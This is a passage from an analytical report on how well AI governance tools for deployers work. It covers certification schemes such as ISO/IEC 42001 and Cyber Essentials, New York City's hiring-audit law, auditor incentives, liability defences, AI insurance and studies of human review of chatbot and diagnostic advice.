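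The large matched comparisons deserve more weight than the Iranian study or the Spanish survey. Together, the comparisons suggest that safety certification prevented some injuries on average, probably more than a few per cent but less than the 28% on the Ontario billboard. A particular firm can't use them to predict its own results, because the industries that benefited differed from place to place.

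Environmental certificates raise the same doubts about who adopts them. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues cite their earlier finding that adoption of the European Union's environmental management scheme was six times greater in industries with worse environmental performance. They read research on ISO 14001, the international environmental standard, as suggesting that results depend largely on how thoroughly managers and employees put it into practice.

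### Five controls and an insurance statistic

Unlike ISO standards, the British government's Cyber Essentials scheme requires five specific technical controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, limits on user access and protection against malware. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and an outside body verifies the assessment. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems.

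In an October 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, UK minister Feryal Clark said that organisations certified under Cyber Essentials were 92% less likely to make a claim on their insurance, and presented this as proof that the scheme works. *Cyber Essentials FAQs*, a leaflet from the National Cyber Security Centre, repeats the figure as "92% fewer insurance claims".

Neither source describes any adjustment for differences between the two groups. Organisations that apply for a security certificate probably take more care than others, and they may differ in size and industry. Differences between types of firm can by themselves produce a fourfold gap in the share that face cyberattacks. In an Israeli survey, more than 80% of large firms with high revenue and a strong internet presence had dealt with a cyberattack in the past year, compared with 20% of small firms with little online presence.

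However, a 92% reduction leaves 8 claims where there would have been 100, and selection is unlikely to explain all of a difference that large. The scheme probably prevents some claims, but nobody can work out how many from this statistic.

A better comparison would follow organisations from before they certified and match them with others of the same size, industry and claims history. Insurers already hold much of this information.

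*Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which consultants carried out for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), relied mainly on surveys of 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. Among the holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. The uncertified organisations were similarly confident in their own security, which DSIT took as a sign of overconfidence.

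Certificate holders also thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place without certification. If they were right, certification prevented almost no harm, however well the controls work. But some said in interviews that they had discovered gaps through the certification process, so certificate holders may have overestimated what they would have done without it.

The evidence for the controls themselves is stronger. DSIT cites research from 2015 in which the controls dealt with 99% of a set of weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet, compared with none without the controls. This shows how well the controls can work when applied properly, but not how often certified organisations apply them that way.

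DSIT surveyed 53 organisations that were certified to ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials technical controls. This is the evaluation's most relevant finding for AI because ISO 27001, an information-security standard, has the same general structure as ISO/IEC 42001.

The sample is small, so even if it were random, the true share could be anywhere from about 29% to 55%. Some organisations may also have had good reasons to omit a control, or may have covered the same risk another way. Even so, one would expect this result from a standard that lets each firm choose its own measures. A firm can assess its risks, document its choices, satisfy an auditor and still lack a basic control such as prompt software updates. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the furniture retailer could similarly be certified whether or not it chose to limit the refunds its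 assistant can issue.

### Estimating what security precautions prevent

Even when researchers know exactly which precautions a firm takes, those precautions can appear harmful in a simple comparison. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, uses the Israeli survey, which a government agency conducted in 2020 and 2021. The survey asked firms which of 20 precautions they took and whether they had needed to handle an attack in the past 12 months. Answering was compulsory, and 81% of the firms replied.

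Gandal and colleagues picked out six basic precautions:

- strong passwords;
- up-to-date systems;
- two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password;
- protection against malware;
- software that its maker still supports;
- encryption.

After adjustment for size, industry and internet use, firms with all six precautions were about 10 percentage points more likely to report an incident than firms without them. This is probably because firms buy better security after an attack, or because they expect one. The survey did not record when firms adopted each precaution.

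To get around this, Gandal and colleagues used an instrumental variable, which is something that makes firms more likely to take precautions and affects incidents only through those precautions. An ideal example would be a lottery that gave free security software to half of all firms. If the winners later had fewer incidents, the software would be the only plausible reason.

There was no lottery, so they used a government guidance document from June 2017. They restricted the analysis to 993 firms that knew of it and compared the 384 that said they had implemented it fully with the 609 that had done so partly or not at all. The calculation has three steps:

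1. Firms that had fully implemented the guidance were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six precautions, after adjustment for their other characteristics.
2. They were about 5.8 points less likely to report an incident, again after adjustment.
3. If the precautions explain the whole difference in incidents, having all six must lower the probability of an incident by 5.8 ÷ 15.4, or about 38 percentage points.

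For the firms most at risk, which were large, had high revenue, and used cloud services and e-commerce, this means a fall from 80% to 42%. In a similar calculation for all 20 precautions, the figure for such a firm falls from 81% to 58% when it has 18 instead of 13.

The first estimate is too imprecise to distinguish a very large benefit from a modest one or none. Its standard error is 22 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 81 points to an increase of 5. For a firm that starts at a probability of 80%, that range extends from below zero, which is impossible, to 85%.

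The choice of instrument is a bigger problem. Gandal and colleagues treat a firm's claim to have fully implemented the 140-odd pages of guidance as a sign of vigilance, without assuming the claim is true. They argue that vigilance is as good as random among otherwise similar firms and affects incidents only through the six precautions. But a vigilant firm probably also trains its staff, restricts who can transfer money, and notices suspicious emails before they become incidents. The six precautions may not include any of these measures.

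Small violations of the assumption change the estimate a lot because the calculation divides by 15.4%. If 3 of the 5.8 points come from good habits that the six precautions don't cover, the precautions explain only 2.8 points, and their estimated effect drops from 38 points to 18.

One comparison in the data suggests this concern is real. Among firms that already had all six precautions, 47% of those that had fully implemented the guidance reported an incident, compared with 65% of the rest. Gandal and colleagues think the first group had adopted the precautions earlier, before an attack forced them to. The same gap would appear if vigilance itself prevented incidents.

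The researchers accept that the instrument is imperfect. They regard their estimate as conservative because some firms may have implemented the guidance in response to an attack, which would make the precautions look less effective than they are. The bias could also run the other way. A manager who has just dealt with an attack may be less willing to say that the firm had implemented everything, which would make full implementation look more protective than it was.

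Incidents are also an indirect measure of harm. The survey counts attempted attacks that the firm's security staff had to handle, and only about 10% of firms with an incident reported any damage. The study is therefore moderate evidence that basic precautions help, but very weak evidence for the figure of 42%. It doesn't test certification. Gandal and colleagues cite two studies of ISO 27001. One found mixed effects on the technical security of Norwegian electricity-grid operators. The other found that firms' stock returns were lower than expected when they became compliant.

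### Hospitals that bought more security

A firm can buy security tools without using them well. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) studied more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 data breaches from 2005 to 2013. Hospitals with more kinds of security technology had more breaches, although the researchers had expected them to have fewer.

As in Israel, hospitals at greater risk may have bought more protection. Angst and colleagues proposed another explanation, based on Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling. They suggested that some hospitals adopt technology substantively, by building it into daily work, while others adopt it symbolically, to satisfy regulators and the public.

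Angst and colleagues had no direct measure of whether each hospital was a symbolic or a substantive adopter, so they used a statistical model that sorted hospitals into two groups by how their risk of a breach changed over time. They labelled the group whose risk rose steeply symbolic adopters, and the group whose risk levelled off after 2006 substantive adopters.

This comes close to assuming the conclusion. If a teacher labels pupils "lazy" because their marks fell, the labels can't show that laziness lowers marks. The kinds of hospital in each group do give the theory some independent support. Angst and colleagues had predicted that symbolic adopters would more often be small, old, for-profit, or part of a small hospital chain, and six of their seven predictions of this kind were correct. But small hospitals may also have fewer security staff, which could lead to breaches even if they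 didn't adopt technology for show.

The expected benefit for substantive adopters did not appear either. The theory predicted that more security technology would be associated with a falling risk of a breach in this group, but the risk showed no clear change over time. Among symbolic adopters, more security technology was associated with a growing risk. The study is good evidence that counting security products is a poor way to judge security, but much weaker evidence that sincere adoption prevents breaches.

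The timing of a security investment may matter more than the sincerity behind it. Gandal and colleagues cite other research in which hospitals that invested in security before their first breach were less likely to suffer one later. For the furniture retailer, this would mean limiting the assistant's powers before launch rather than after the first complaints.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI

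ISO/IEC 42001 auditors work much as OHSAS 18001 auditors did, and the audited firm pays in both cases, so the auditing arrangements are similar enough for a useful comparison. If being paid by the firms they audited made safety auditors lenient, they were already lenient when injuries fell by an estimated 20% in the United States. Doubts about auditors are therefore not enough to dismiss AI certification.

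Businesses already depended on suppliers before they adopted AI. A business can't repair faults in its operating system, just as a retailer can't repair a language model. Two of the six basic precautions in the Israeli survey, installing updates promptly and using supported software, rely on the maker's repairs. A deployer can still do useful work when someone else owns the technology. With AI, however, an update can introduce a new fault into every answer, and a firm that uses a hosted model may have little say over when the update arrives.

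Models also change much faster than the audit cycle. If a developer releases a new version every two months, an auditor who visits once a year sees one version in six. OpenAI withdrew within days the GPT-4o update that flattered users. But building sites and cyberattacks also change quickly, and certification appeared to work on building sites in Ontario and British Columbia. An annual audit can be enough if it confirms that the firm runs its own checks whenever something changes. The retailer would need to ask its assistant the same few hundred questions after each update. If the firm tests only before the auditor's visit, rapid change seriously weakens certification.

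A larger difference is that safety managers usually know what to do about a hazard. A guard keeps hands out of a saw, and a harness stops a fall. A management system can therefore reduce injuries by getting a firm to do what experts already recommend. Some AI risks also have known safeguards. Software that refuses any refund above €50 will prevent large false refunds whichever model the business uses. There is no comparable safeguard against a model that ranks job applicants unfairly or gives a patient a plausible wrong answer. For such risks, a firm can follow its framework diligently and still choose a safeguard that doesn't work. The injury studies can't show how often that would happen.

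People also tend to notice injuries. An injured roofer knows that he is hurt, his employer must usually report it, and an insurer may have to pay. Researchers can use these reports to measure the effect of a standard, and the firm can use them to check whether its precautions are working. An AI system's mistakes often leave no such record. The retailer can find them more easily than most firms, since it can store every conversation and have someone count the false promises in a sample. It could have better data than a factory whose workers hide minor injuries. But when an employer rejects a good applicant because of a biased ranking, neither of them receives a report of the mistake, so a management system that depends on correcting observed mistakes has few to correct.

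The comparison with AI certification is weakest on who pays for the harm. Injured employees cost a firm money through absence and insurance premiums, and the Canadian programmes also rewarded firms directly for reducing claims. The decline was mainly in expensive injuries, while injuries without lost time stayed at the same level in both Ontario and British Columbia. This fits the prediction, drawn from Coglianese and Lazer's theory, that voluntary adoption most reduces harms that cost the firm money. AI certification may likewise do little for customers who believe a false refusal and never complain.

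## Whether AI rules for deployers are followed and checked

Unlike a voluntary certificate, a law covers firms that would rather do nothing. In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, and its requirement is the most closely studied AI rule for deployers. Most of these tools are specialised products that score or rank applicants, not general-purpose models. But the employers are in much the same position as other deployers, because they typically lease the software from a vendor that trains and maintains it.

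### The duty and the calculation

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the results on their website before using the tool, and must tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

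The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

The city's rules illustrate this with an invented tool that picks applicants for interview. These are some of the figures:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
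| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

US regulators generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. In the table, only Native American women fall below it, but there were just 17 of them, too few to support a firm conclusion. If the tool had picked one more, their ratio would have been 0.90. They also make up less than 2% of the data, and the city lets auditors leave out groups that small.

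When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. In the city's second example, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". 75% of Hispanic men score above the median, compared with 25% of Asian women, so the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. The employer could keep using this tool under Local Law 144, which requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but someone has to bring a case under them.

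### Few audits, and no count of the missing ones

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search as a job seeker might for the audits and notices of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The search and a follow-up survey of employers found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers that had jobs open in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

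Some of the 95% of employers did not break the law, because they use no such tool or use one in a way the law does not cover. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer that gives a software ranking 60% of the weight and a recruiter's notes 40% needs an audit, but one that uses the same software and reverses the weights does not. Each employer decides for itself whether the rules cover its tool.

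Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer violated the law or was never covered by it. They could count the employers that had complied, but not those the law covered. Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

General-purpose models would probably make the boundary harder to draw. If the furniture retailer's personnel department asks a chatbot to rank applications, the ranking is the kind of output the law describes. If it asks for a summary of each application and the summaries play down career breaks, the chatbot may influence the decision just as much without giving a score, ranking or recommendation.

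Employers also have a reason not to publish an audit, because a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more than the fines for a full year of violations, which come to at most $547,500. Publishing a ratio of 0.7 gives possible claimants evidence they could not easily have obtained otherwise. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post it. One employer in the Cornell sample had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, although it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

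This may explain why the published results looked so good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but the auditors in the companion study believed that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, would score below 0.8 for at least one group.

### What the city checked

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Vilda Vera Mayuga, then its commissioner, told the city council in June 2025 that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce it. She also said that the department had not received many complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

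In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective". The department had found one problem in its review of 32 companies' published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

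Some of these potential violations may turn out to be lawful, but the difference is too large for a few borderline cases to explain. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and could consult the city's technology office, but according to DLA Piper, it used neither in reaching its decisions. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published something, so the review tested whether the city could spot a defective audit and left out employers that had posted none.

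The small number of complaints is also poor evidence that employers were complying. To complain, rejected applicants have to know that a tool ranked them and that a law covers it, and then reach the right office. When the Comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so gains from stricter enforcement.

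The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to train staff, track complaints and sometimes ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely tried it.

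The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an agency with more money, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. These include Local Law 144, but it is not yet clear whether employers will face more penalties under it.

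### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year collecting every published audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 44 reports covering 116 audits of particular tools and positions. About 2% of the 500 largest US companies had published an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% of them used software to track job applicants. Such software often does some automated ranking, but not always in a way the law covers.

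At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This can be consistent with the Cornell search, where nine in 386 ratios were below 0.8, because one report can contain dozens of ratios. If 2.3% of all ratios fell below 0.8 at random, a report with 30 ratios would have about a 50% chance of including at least one low ratio (1 − 0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.5). Gerchick and colleagues also had a larger and later collection. All the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex.

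Missing data are a more serious problem than low ratios. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several audits these outnumbered the applicants who had. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, which gives women a ratio of 0.90, and the tool also assessed 20 people of unknown sex. If all 20 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 45 ÷ 120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would be 0.75. If all 20 were women and all advanced, the rate would be 65 ÷ 120 and the ratio 1.08. In general, for a group with *a* applicants, *s* of whom advanced, and *x* applicants of unknown background:

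s ÷ (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

Gerchick and colleagues calculated these limits for the published audits that included the necessary numbers. The lower limit fell below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios. This is a worst case, because it assigns every unknown applicant to a single group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the share was 28%, so a reported ratio of 0.85 still doesn't reliably show that the true ratio is above 0.8.

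The rules allow auditors to use test data when an employer has too few real records, and 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of data from real applicants. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Because the tool did not produce those scores, they would show roughly equal treatment of every group no matter how biased the tool was.

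Auditors who used real data could lawfully pool records from several employers, which can help when one employer has few applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in reports that JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies had posted for tools from the vendor HireVue, all audited by DCI Consulting. A reader of a pooled report may learn how a tool performs across an industry but nothing about the employer that posted the report, which matters because employers set their own cut-off scores.

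The law's measure for scoring tools does not show the effect of those cut-offs. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer uses the scores to interview only the top 100 applicants, and 70 of them are men, it interviews 14% of the men and 6% of the women. The impact ratio for interviews is 0.43, but the law does not require the auditor to calculate it.

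### Whether hiring became fairer

An employer can publish an honest audit every year and still discriminate as much as before. The law's supporters expect publication to reduce discrimination because applicants will avoid employers with bad ratios and vendors will improve their tools to keep customers. Applicants are unlikely to do this if trained students often can't find the audits in half an hour. Vendors are more likely to respond, because a few of them supply many employers, but this depends on bad results becoming public.

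Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination in hiring, increased it or only made it harder to monitor. No published study appears to have measured its effect on who gets hired. The 2023 and 2024 audits are hard to compare because Gerchick and colleagues found a follow-up for only 13 of 25 reports from the first year, and some of those follow-ups reused data from the same period. Many audits also failed to identify the version of the tool, so a better ratio could reflect a better tool or a different set of applicants.

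One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York to comply with the law, but still used them elsewhere. The law changed this employer's behaviour, but that helps applicants only if the recruiters who replaced the tools are less biased than the tools were, and no law requires an audit of the recruiters.

A stronger test would be to apply to the same large employers for jobs inside and outside the city, using applications that differ only in the race or sex suggested by the applicant's name. If the gap in interview invitations between groups is smaller inside the city, and was not smaller before July 2023, the law has probably helped. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated tools affect employees. That study could provide some of the missing evidence if it also covers applicants.

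### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor. Under the city's rules, the auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, be employed by the employer or the vendor during the audit, or have a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor may still choose and pay the auditor. In the City of New York's example, the employer asks the vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives its data to the auditor. An auditor who reports bad ratios may not be hired again the next year. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that marked tools as having "passed" various tests, and they found no published audit in which it had marked a tool as having failed.

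The best evidence on whether this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half of them, the control group, went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others the researchers changed four things:

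- a lottery assigned the auditor to the plant;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee;
- an independent team returned to a random selection of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which is hard to explain as careless measurement. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report a non-compliant plant as compliant.

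Plants with the reformed audits also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group. If pollution followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would move a plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, which makes sense because Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme cases.

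The trial is strong evidence that auditors' incentives affect both honesty and harm, because the researchers randomly assigned plants to the two groups. It has two limits as a guide to designing AI audits. Duflo and colleagues made all the changes at once, so the effect of the lottery without the repeat measurements is unknown. The auditors also measured a harmful substance against a legal limit, for a regulator that could act on the result, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor mostly examines processes. Better incentives would make that auditor's account of the retailer's processes more truthful, but the account could still omit how often the assistant misleads customers.

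When certification is voluntary, untrustworthy firms may be more likely to apply for it. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared websites that displayed a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with websites that did not, using independent test results for problems such as spam and malicious downloads. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. A dubious site gains more from a seal than a well-known shop does, so a certifier with easy standards attracts dubious sites. Sites in a stricter scheme run by the Better Business Bureau were slightly more trustworthy than average.

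TRUSTe certified privacy practices, and Edelman's data also covered other misconduct, so a site could deserve its seal and still send spam. But in 2014 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had, more than 1,000 times, skipped the yearly reviews it advertised. TRUSTe settled the case.

The table compares the auditing arrangements. For ISO/IEC 42001, they resemble the old system in Gujarat more than the reformed one.

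| | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who checks the auditor? | What does the auditor examine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, rarely | Emissions |
| Gujarat, reformed | A lottery | A central fund | A team that repeats some measurements | Emissions |
| Local Law 144 | The employer or vendor | The employer or vendor | The city, mainly after complaints | Selection or scoring rates by group |
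| ISO/IEC 42001 | The firm | The firm | An accreditation body, if the certifier is accredited | Processes and records |

ISO/IEC 42006 requires certification bodies to use auditors who understand AI systems and their risks. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older standard that covers certifiers of all kinds of management systems. The older standard bars certifiers from consulting on management systems they certify and requires them to identify threats to their impartiality. These rules should prevent the worst conflicts of interest, such as an auditor auditing its own work, but they still let a business choose its certifier, pay it directly and later switch to a more lenient one.

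Accreditation bodies supervise certifiers by reviewing files and watching some audits. In Gujarat, by contrast, a second team measured the same chimney. The equivalent for the retailer would be a second auditor who drew a new sample of conversations and counted the false refund promises. If the first auditor had reported one in a thousand and the second found one in a hundred, the first auditor would lose money or future work.

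Audits that firms choose and pay for can still be useful, as the fall in injuries at certified US workplaces suggests. Those firms had their own reasons to avoid injuries, so even a lenient auditor could help them find hazards. A conflict of interest does the most harm when a firm mainly wants the certificate.

### Liability and legal defences

Businesses that have to pay for the harm they cause have a reason to adopt safeguards even without inspections. Liability also lets them choose their safeguards, and they gain nothing from ones that don't work. The weakness of liability is that someone has to notice the harm, trace it to the business and make a claim. A customer who loses €500 on a sofa may do so, but a rejected job applicant rarely can.

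Some laws, such as the Texas one described earlier, give a legal defence to firms that follow a framework. Since 2018, Ohio has offered businesses a defence against data breach lawsuits if they reasonably conform to a recognised security framework, such as NIST's or the ISO 27000 family. Supporters of these defences argue that "reasonable care" is a vague standard, and that a firm is more likely to invest in precautions if it knows which ones a court will accept.

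The effect of such a defence on harm depends on what a firm has to prove. Suppose the retailer's assistant causes customers €100,000 of losses a year, which the retailer has to compensate in full. A working limit on refund promises would cost €20,000 and reduce the losses to €40,000. A certificate would cost €15,000. Under a lenient defence, the certificate alone cuts the retailer's compensation bill by 80%. Under a strict defence, the retailer gets that reduction only if it also proves that the limit works.

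| The retailer pays for | Its yearly cost, no defence | Its yearly cost, lenient defence | Its yearly cost, strict defence | Losses to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €100,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| The limit | €60,000 | €60,000 | €60,000 | €40,000 |
| The certificate | €115,000 | €35,000 | €115,000 | €100,000 |
| Both | €75,000 | €43,000 | €43,000 | €40,000 |

With no defence, the retailer's cheapest option is to install the limit. With the lenient defence, the cheapest option is to buy the certificate and leave the assistant as it is, so customers lose €60,000 more than they would with no defence. The strict defence again gives the retailer a reason to install the limit. But in this example it improves safety no more than ordinary liability did, and customers recover only €8,000 of the €40,000 they lose.

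A defence could do more good where firms underestimate their liability or don't know which safeguards to use. It can do little where claims are rare. If only one customer in ten asks for compensation, the retailer expects to pay €10,000 a year. That is less than the price of either the limit or the certificate, so the retailer buys neither, with or without a defence. Claims over ranking tools are probably rare too, which is an argument for inspections and fines in recruitment.

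In practice, judges decide how strict a defence is, and the employment rulings that Krieger and colleagues studied suggest that many judges would accept written policies alone.

Ohio's 2018 law, which gives a legal defence to firms that follow a framework, may offer a way to measure the effect. Researchers could compare serious data breaches among all firms in Ohio with those in similar states that had no such defence, before and after 2018. Including every firm would avoid the problem that firms choose whether to adopt a framework, which biases comparisons between adopters and others. The study would still need to account for other changes in state law and for differences in how fully firms report breaches.

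Unlike a lenient defence, Local Law 144 may discourage compliance. An employer that publishes an honest audit may increase its legal risk, while one that publishes nothing risks a small and unlikely fine. If an employer expects a 1% chance of a $547,500 penalty, not publishing costs it $5,475 on average. A legislature could bar the use of published ratios in lawsuits, but rejected applicants would then lose some of their best evidence. It could instead require every employer to file its audit with the city, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend, so that the city is more likely to notice missing audits.

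### Insurance

An insurer that has to pay for a firm's mistakes has a reason to find out which safeguards prevent them. It can visit the firm, refuse cover or charge a higher premium. It also sees claims from many customers, so it could learn things that a single firm can't.

Insurers have so far found AI risks hard to price, and some avoid covering them. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. If the retailer's insurer adopts such an exclusion, the retailer must pay for its assistant's mistakes itself. That gives it a stronger reason to prevent them, if it knows about the exclusion, but it may be unable to compensate customers after a large failure. Insurers especially worry about a fault in a widely used model, because it could produce thousands of claims in the same week.

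Other companies have begun to sell insurance specifically for AI. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, has offered policies through the Lloyd's of London market since 2025 that pay for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. An insurer selling such a policy has to test how well the tool performs at the start and can't rely on the firm's internal policies alone.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, combines a standard with insurance. Its standard, AIUC-1, is meant for AI agents and covers security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability and effects on society. Certification requires a review of the applicant's procedures and technical tests of the agent, which are repeated during the year. This comes closer to measuring results than ISO/IEC 42001 does, and repeated tests suit models that change every few months. But the start-up wants to sell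 certificates and policies, and an underwriter that earns fees while another insurer pays the claims has less reason to be strict.

An insurer may also give the retailer a discount for stating on its application form that it has an AI policy or a certificate, because that answer is easy to collect. The discount will often be too small to influence the retailer. Ten per cent off a €5,000 premium is €500 a year, far less than the cost of the certificate or the refund limit. Premiums that rise after claims reward results more directly, as the rebates for Canadian employers did, but they also encourage firms to settle complaints quietly and report fewer of them.

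Claims data could show which of these signals predict harm. No insurer appears to have published a comparison of AI-related claims at firms with and without a framework, and a raw comparison would prove little, as with the Cyber Essentials figures. If 2% of firms made an AI claim each year and a framework halved that, an insurer would need about 2,300 adopters and as many similar non-adopters to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. Insurers could reach those numbers sooner by pooling their records, as long as they recorded which safeguards each firm had in operation when it bought the policy, and not only which certificates it held.

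## Whether the safeguards deployers are told to use work

Until insurers publish such records, the best evidence on individual safeguards comes from experiments on language models and the people who use them. These experiments are closer to the furniture retailer's situation than injury rates or hiring audits. But nearly all of them count wrong answers under test conditions and don't measure whether those answers harm customers.

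### Human review

Article 26 of the AI Act and Colorado's new law both depend on a person to check an AI system's output. That person has to suspect an error, find it and then act on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on chatbots and similar tools, treats these steps separately because people can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and miss the mistake.

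In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave 359 people reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer. About a third worked alone. The others could consult a chatbot, which gave the right answer on some problems and confidently gave the tempting wrong one on others. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time.

| | Problems solved correctly |
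|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

If the chatbot is right with probability q, its users do better than people working alone when:

71.0q + 31.5(1 − q) > 45.8, which means q > 0.36

So even a chatbot that was right 40% of the time would have raised the average score on these problems. The retailer's staff could likewise do better work with a good model and still be poor at catching its mistakes. People who do well alone have more to lose from bad advice, so the model would have to be right more often to help them.

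Professionals are also vulnerable to errors in AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six invented cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% in the group with error-free advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases they affected. The errors therefore did substantial damage despite the training, though the trial can't show whether the training helped because it had no untrained group.

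Experience gives radiologists some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

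In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted, with rates of 55% for the largest errors and 29% for the smallest. The earlier retailer example was based on reviewers catching half of all errors. That rate looks slightly optimistic for experts and very optimistic for people who behave like Shaw and Nave's participants.

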